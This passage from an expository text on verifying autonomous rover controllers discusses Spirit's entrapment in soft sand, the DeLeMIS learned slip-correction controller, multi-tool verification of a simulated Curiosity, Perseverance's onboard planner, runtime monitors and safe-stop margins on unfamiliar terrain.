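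The ground can also change without warning, as it did under NASA's Mars rover Spirit in 2009. According to NASA, Spirit was driving beside a low plateau when its wheels broke through a crust and churned into soft sand underneath. The Planetary Society's *Highlights from today's Spirit press briefing* reports that the sand filled a small crater that nobody could see in the images because it showed only in the subtle shape of the surface. The left wheels were in the crater, while the right wheels were on firmer ground. JPL's *Soft Ground Puts Spirit in Danger Despite Gain in Daily Energy* (2009), a status report from the NASA laboratory that operated the rover, says that the five working wheels had sunk about halfway into the ground by early May.

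The team suspended driving and began to reproduce the soil on Earth. *Stuck on Mars, Spirit Rover Does Science* describes a mixture of diatomaceous earth, powdered clay and play sand, which a crew shaped to match the site so that engineers could practise with a test rover. The engineers therefore had a model of this ground only after Spirit was stuck in it. The rover never got out, and Scientific American's *Unfree Spirit* reports that NASA declared it a "stationary research platform" in January 2010.

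A proof about a rover needs an environment model that includes slip, the fraction of wheel travel that does not move the rover forward. If the model allows any slip from 0 to 0.6, the rover moves between 4 and 10 metres when its wheels roll 10 metres, and a controller that measures its position can correct for the difference. But if the model allows a slip of 1 for an unlimited time, no controller can be proved to get the rover to its destination, because the wheels could spin forever without moving it. Ruling out that case requires evidence about the ground, which is scarce before the rover arrives.

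Data from similar ground on Earth helps only partly. *Towards learning-based trajectory tracking control for a planetary exploration rover* (Lakatos, Baldauf and Turnwald, 2024) describes test campaigns with a prototype rover on the volcano Etna in 2017 and 2022. Engineers fitted a slip model there to improve the rover's estimates of distance travelled, which it computes from wheel rotations. The terrain varied so much that a model with fixed settings still produced significant errors.

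### A recurrent network that corrects the controller's predictions

The same prototype later drove with a recurrent network in its controller. This was part of DeLeMIS, a project funded by the European Space Agency (ESA) and carried out by the German company e:fs TechHub and the German Aerospace Center. The rover has four wheels, weighs less than 40 kg and is a little over a metre long.

Its controller follows a planned path by model predictive control. At every step, it uses a model to predict where different sequences of commands would take the rover, and chooses the sequence with the best predicted result. The basic model is linear and leaves out slip. The network's task is to predict the error this model will make:

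eₖ₊₁ = A eₖ + B uₖ + N(γₖ).

Here eₖ is the rover's deviation from the path at step k, made up of the errors along the path, to the side and in heading. The command correction is uₖ, and A and B are the matrices of the linear model. N(γₖ) is the network's prediction of the linear model's error. In an earlier version without memory, the input γₖ consisted of the current deviations, the actual and desired speeds, the rover's tilt and the last commands. The recurrent version can also use earlier inputs, which lets it detect slip. Lakatos and colleagues tried several designs and found an LSTM with four hidden layers of about 25 units each particularly suitable.

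*DeLeMIS Executive Summary* (Turnwald, Baldauf and colleagues, 2024) describes four drives in an indoor soil bed. On the first, the rover drove three laps of a figure of eight without the network. The team then trained the network on the recorded data, which took about three minutes on the rover's own computer. The second drive, on a new path, was the baseline: the network made predictions, but the controller did not use them. On the third, the controller used the predictions on the same path. The team then retrained the network on data from the third drive and repeated the path for the fourth. The table gives the root mean square deviation from the path.

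| Drive | Along the path | To the side | Overall, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: predictions ignored | 0.306 m | 0.092 m | 0.320 m |
| 3: predictions used | 0.208 m | 0.034 m | 0.210 m |
| 4: predictions used after retraining | 0.180 m | 0.031 m | 0.203 m |

Using the predictions reduced the overall deviation by 34% and the sideways deviation by 64%. The summary gives the overall improvement after retraining as 36%, but the two components in the last row combine to 0.183 metres, not the reported 0.203, which would make the improvement 43%.

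These results come from one drive per configuration, so they don't show how much the deviation varies from drive to drive. They are also weak evidence about unfamiliar ground, because the network was trained and tested on the same bed of artificial lunar soil. Only the path was new on the third drive, and by the fourth the network had been trained on that path too. The test bed had no obstacles, and ten cameras around it measured the rover's position. A rover on Mars has to estimate its own position, which slip makes harder.

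The network explained about 90% of the variation in the validation data, but this too is an average, and a proof requires a limit on the largest error. In a test where the controller did not use the predictions, Lakatos and colleagues found that the network predicted all the major errors but not their exact size.

Turnwald and colleagues list methods for formal analysis of performance and robustness as the most important future work. Such an analysis would be harder than the one for the two spring-coupled carts. The carts' network had learned to imitate a predictive controller, so the proof didn't have to include an optimisation problem. In DeLeMIS, the controller solves an optimisation problem at every time step and uses the network for each step it looks ahead. The network also has gates, which star sets and hybrid zonotopes cannot represent exactly. In addition, no known equation describes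 the soil's true response.

Computer restarts would complicate the proof further. Spirit had computer resets and "episodes of amnesia" a few weeks before it got stuck, according to JPL's report on the rover. If a restart clears the hidden state while a rover is halfway up a slope, the controller is in a situation that no uninterrupted run produces. An invariant that covers only uninterrupted runs might not include it.

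### Several tools for one simulated Curiosity

Researchers have proved properties of a rover's higher-level software, which decides which place to visit next. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020), a simulated version of NASA's Curiosity rover patrols three waypoints on a known map. It has to skip a waypoint while the radiation there is high, and must not open its arm or mast in strong wind.

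Cardoso and colleagues divided the software into parts and chose a different tool for each.

| Part | Tool | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Program that makes the decisions | AJPF, a model checker | after setting off for A, the agent eventually believes that it is at A |
| Interface between the agent and its environment | Dafny, a program verifier | the agent chooses no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
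| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | every goal sent to the arm eventually gets a result |
| Assumptions about the environment | ROSMonitoring, which generates runtime monitors | wind and radiation readings are positive |

AJPF searches through the possible executions of the decision program itself. The program stores its memory as a list of explicit beliefs, such as "at A", so a requirement can refer to a belief by name. Twenty true-or-false beliefs have about a million combinations, which a model checker can often search completely. The LSTM in DeLeMIS has no such named beliefs, since no number in its hidden state is known to mean "the ground is soft".

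For the second part, Cardoso and colleagues wrote a simplified model of the agent's decisions in Dafny. Programmers annotate a Dafny program with conditions that must hold before and after each piece of code, and an automated theorem prover checks them. They verified that the program classifies a waypoint as "Fine" whenever its wind and radiation are both below 5. They also verified, as a loop invariant, that the rover is never at B while the radiation there is too high. The model assumes that radiation at B decays over time, so it does not cover a sudden increase after the rover arrives.

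The third part uses a process algebra, a notation for sequences of events and how programs exchange them. The model describes how one program sends a goal to the wheels, arm or mast and another carries it out and reports back. The model checker FDR4 confirmed that each goal starts on the correct component and eventually gets a result.

None of these proofs accounts for the terrain. A command to the wheels gives a direction, a speed and a duration, from which the simulation can estimate the rover's position by dead reckoning. At 0.1 metres per second for 10 seconds, the rover should advance 1 metre, but with a slip of 0.6 it advances only 0.4 metres. The wheels would still report success, and the agent could come to believe that it was at A. Even a rover stuck like Spirit could satisfy both properties, because they concern messages and beliefs, not the rover's true position.

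One could add a belief such as "the ground is soft" and let a learned slip predictor set it. The model checker could then prove that the agent turns back whenever it holds this belief. The proof would not establish that the predictor sets the belief at the right time, just as proofs about the car's safety layer did not establish that the cameras had detected the pedestrian.

### From a formal model to a runtime monitor

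A runtime monitor is a program that checks whether a stated condition holds while a system runs. Cardoso and colleagues used their formal models to decide what the monitors should check. For example, the Dafny proof relies on certain conditions on wind and radiation, which the researchers rewrote in a language for monitors. ROSMonitoring then generated a monitor from these conditions and placed it between the parts of the rover's software, so that every relevant message had to pass through it. A wind reading of −3 would violate the wind condition, showing that the proof no longer applied to that run.

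Monitors need little computation because they follow only the run that happens, whereas a model checker has to consider every possible run. Monitors can also stay in place after deployment. But this monitor reads messages about the wind rather than measuring it, so it would not flag a faulty sensor that always reported a speed of 2.

The case study demonstrated such monitors for wind and radiation in simulation. It didn't include a condition on wheel slip or show the rover stopping safely after a violation. Cardoso and colleagues leave linking the results from the different tools to future work, so nothing yet guarantees that the separate proofs together form a proof about the whole rover.

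### How engineers verify rovers that fly

*Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (Chien, 2022) surveys the autonomous software that NASA has flown since 1999. In every case it describes, the software was checked mainly through testing and informal methods such as design and code reviews. The formal methods were mostly static code analysers, which search a program for errors, such as misuse of memory, without running it. These tools can improve the code considerably, but they don't prove that a rover avoids a hazard.

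There were a few exceptions. Before the Remote Agent Experiment flew on the Deep Space One probe in 1999, the model checker SPIN found several bugs in how its software coordinated parallel tasks. Engineers used the same tool to look for such bugs in critical parts of Curiosity's software.

Chien gives four reasons why such uses are rare. A formal specification takes a lot of effort to write and may itself contain mistakes. Formal tools are poorly suited to the mixture of geometry, time, energy and other resources in a space mission. An exhaustive search is often too large, and applying the tools well takes rare expertise. Chien nevertheless considers formal methods essential for the future, because the number of test cases grows very rapidly as autonomy becomes more complex, and because testing misses some errors. He cites the Space Shuttle's highly verified flight software, which had 0.1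 remaining defects per thousand lines. At that rate, the 56,000 lines of the Perseverance rover's planner would still contain five or six defects.

That planner has controlled most of Perseverance's schedule since October 2023. It sets the times for the rover to wake, heat its instruments and carry out each activity, and it revises the schedule when an activity runs shorter or longer than expected. It doesn't steer the wheels. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes how JPL gained confidence in the planner.

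Part of the argument is a proof by hand that the planner always finishes its computation. The engineers showed that each part of the algorithm does a limited amount of work for a given input. To make this possible, they replaced a numerical search for the right heating time with a table lookup, which always takes the same short time. The algorithm also never revisits an activity it has already placed. JPL left out a proposed feature that would have adjusted one of the planner's timing settings to the expected computing time, because the benefit did not justify the extra complexity and verification. The proof does not show that the planner's schedules are good or safe, so those properties had to be tested.

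The test campaign began in October 2021. The planner reschedules about once an hour while the rover is awake, and whenever an activity departs from the plan, so the number of possible outcomes is very large. The team concentrated on testing individual functions and added scenarios based on plans that Perseverance had already carried out on Mars. It then ran three short trials on Perseverance between May and July 2023, followed by a final rehearsal with a test rover on Earth.

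By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days, and no anomaly had forced the team to return to the old way of working. If the plans were independent and equally likely to force such a return, that chance would be below about 0.8% per plan, with 95% confidence, by the bound in the section on failure probabilities. But plans for the same rover in the same crater are hardly independent, and the figure wouldn't apply to another mission.

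The planner was still in use in October 2026, when *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reported that it had significantly reduced the rover's idle time. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner increased scientific productivity by more than 10%. *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself* (Farkas, 2026) reports that Perseverance holds the record for the longest distance driven on another world and steered itself most of the way.

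Learned models have also begun to help plan the rover's drives. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude models. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) explains that the AI used images and slope data from orbit to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a detailed simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

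With this procedure, engineers don't have to verify the AI, because they check each route it produces before the rover uses it. This works for a plan made on Earth hours before the drive. But engineers can't check the decisions of a controller that reacts to slip within seconds, since a radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars. The simulation also includes only the ground that engineers know about, so it might represent a crust over soft sand, like the one that trapped Spirit, as firm ground.

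### When the ground breaks an assumption

A proof that a rover meets its requirement on unfamiliar terrain has to assume that the ground behaves within stated limits. A monitor can check this assumption, but the rover also needs enough safety margin to survive a violation until the monitor reacts.

Suppose a rover has to stay within 15 cm of its path. At each step, its controller removes 10% of the current deviation, and the ground adds an unpredicted error of at most 1 cm. If the rover starts within 10 cm of the path, it stays within 10 cm, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. This bound is an inductive invariant, so it holds for any number of steps.

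Suppose the rover enters softer sand, where the unpredicted error can be 5 cm per step. If it kept driving, the deviation could grow towards 50 cm. A monitor that compares each predicted position with the measured one detects the first error above 1 cm, when the deviation is at most 0.9 × 10 + 5 = 14 cm. If the rover stops at once, it is still within its 15 cm limit. The overall guarantee therefore holds even though the 1 cm assumption has failed, but it now depends on the weaker assumption that no single error exceeds 5 cm. Errors in the measured position would require a further margin.

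The rover must also stop somewhere safe. It can usually wait there for instructions from Earth, whereas a stopped car may block traffic. Spirit's team considered waiting several weeks before trying to move the rover again. However, a rover with sunken wheels may be unable to leave, and one that runs on solar power cannot wait indefinitely. JPL noted that wind had cleaned Spirit's solar panels, which gave the team more time, but that dust storms could return.

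A safe stop for a rover should therefore mean one it can drive away from. Suppose the rover can back out as long as its wheels are less than 5 cm deep, and the monitor needs four seconds of driving to confirm severe slip. If the wheels sink by 1 cm per second, the rover stops at 4 cm and can still escape, but at 2 cm per second it stops at 8 cm and is stuck. Stopping is therefore a safe fallback only under its own assumption about the ground, which is hardest to justify where nobody has driven before.

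Emergency stops of this kind have worked in simulations of cars with verified safety layers, where the braking rate was known. On Mars, Perseverance's planner can detect when an activity fails or overruns and change the rover's schedule. Neither example shows that a rover can detect a violated assumption about the soil and stop with a proof that it can get out again.

### Recalibrating the model while driving

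A rover that stops whenever its model is wrong may not get far on new ground, so it would help if the rover could correct the model and continue. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes doing this with a learned world model, a network that predicts how the environment responds to the agent's actions. The agent would build a simplified version of this model that a model checker can analyse, and would keep estimating how far it departs from reality, so that each guarantee comes with a current measure of how much to trust it.

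When the safety margin became too small, the verifier could reject a change to the agent's policy, request more data or refine the model. Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that has learned in the main corridor of a warehouse. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but its training data doesn't include the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it.

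Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, without experiments. It builds on existing methods for simpler settings, such as safe policy improvement, which keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it does at least as well as the old one under all of them. This is similar to planning for the worst model in a robust POMDP. Delgrange notes that these methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments, and that current estimates of a model's error often assume the data keep coming from the same distribution.

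DeLeMIS demonstrated a small part of the idea, since retraining the network between drives appeared to improve its predictions. Its planned mission scenario also includes a short drive near the lander, where the rover would adapt its model to the local ground before going further. The team tested the retrained network by driving again, but this kind of retraining doesn't guarantee any limit on how wrong the new network could be on the next patch of soil.

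Recalibration would also be harder for a rover than for a warehouse robot. A warehouse robot can return to the same corridor hundreds of times, but most of a rover's route is ground it has never touched, which would count as uncertified. To certify that ground in advance, the verifier would have to assume that similar-looking soil behaves similarly, and the crust that Spirit broke through is a counterexample.

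Collecting more data is also risky, because the first soft stretch a rover meets could end the mission. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of one-metre stretches are dangerously soft would require the rover to cross about 300 independent stretches without meeting a soft one. Neighbouring stretches are not independent, so the rover would have to drive more than 300 metres.
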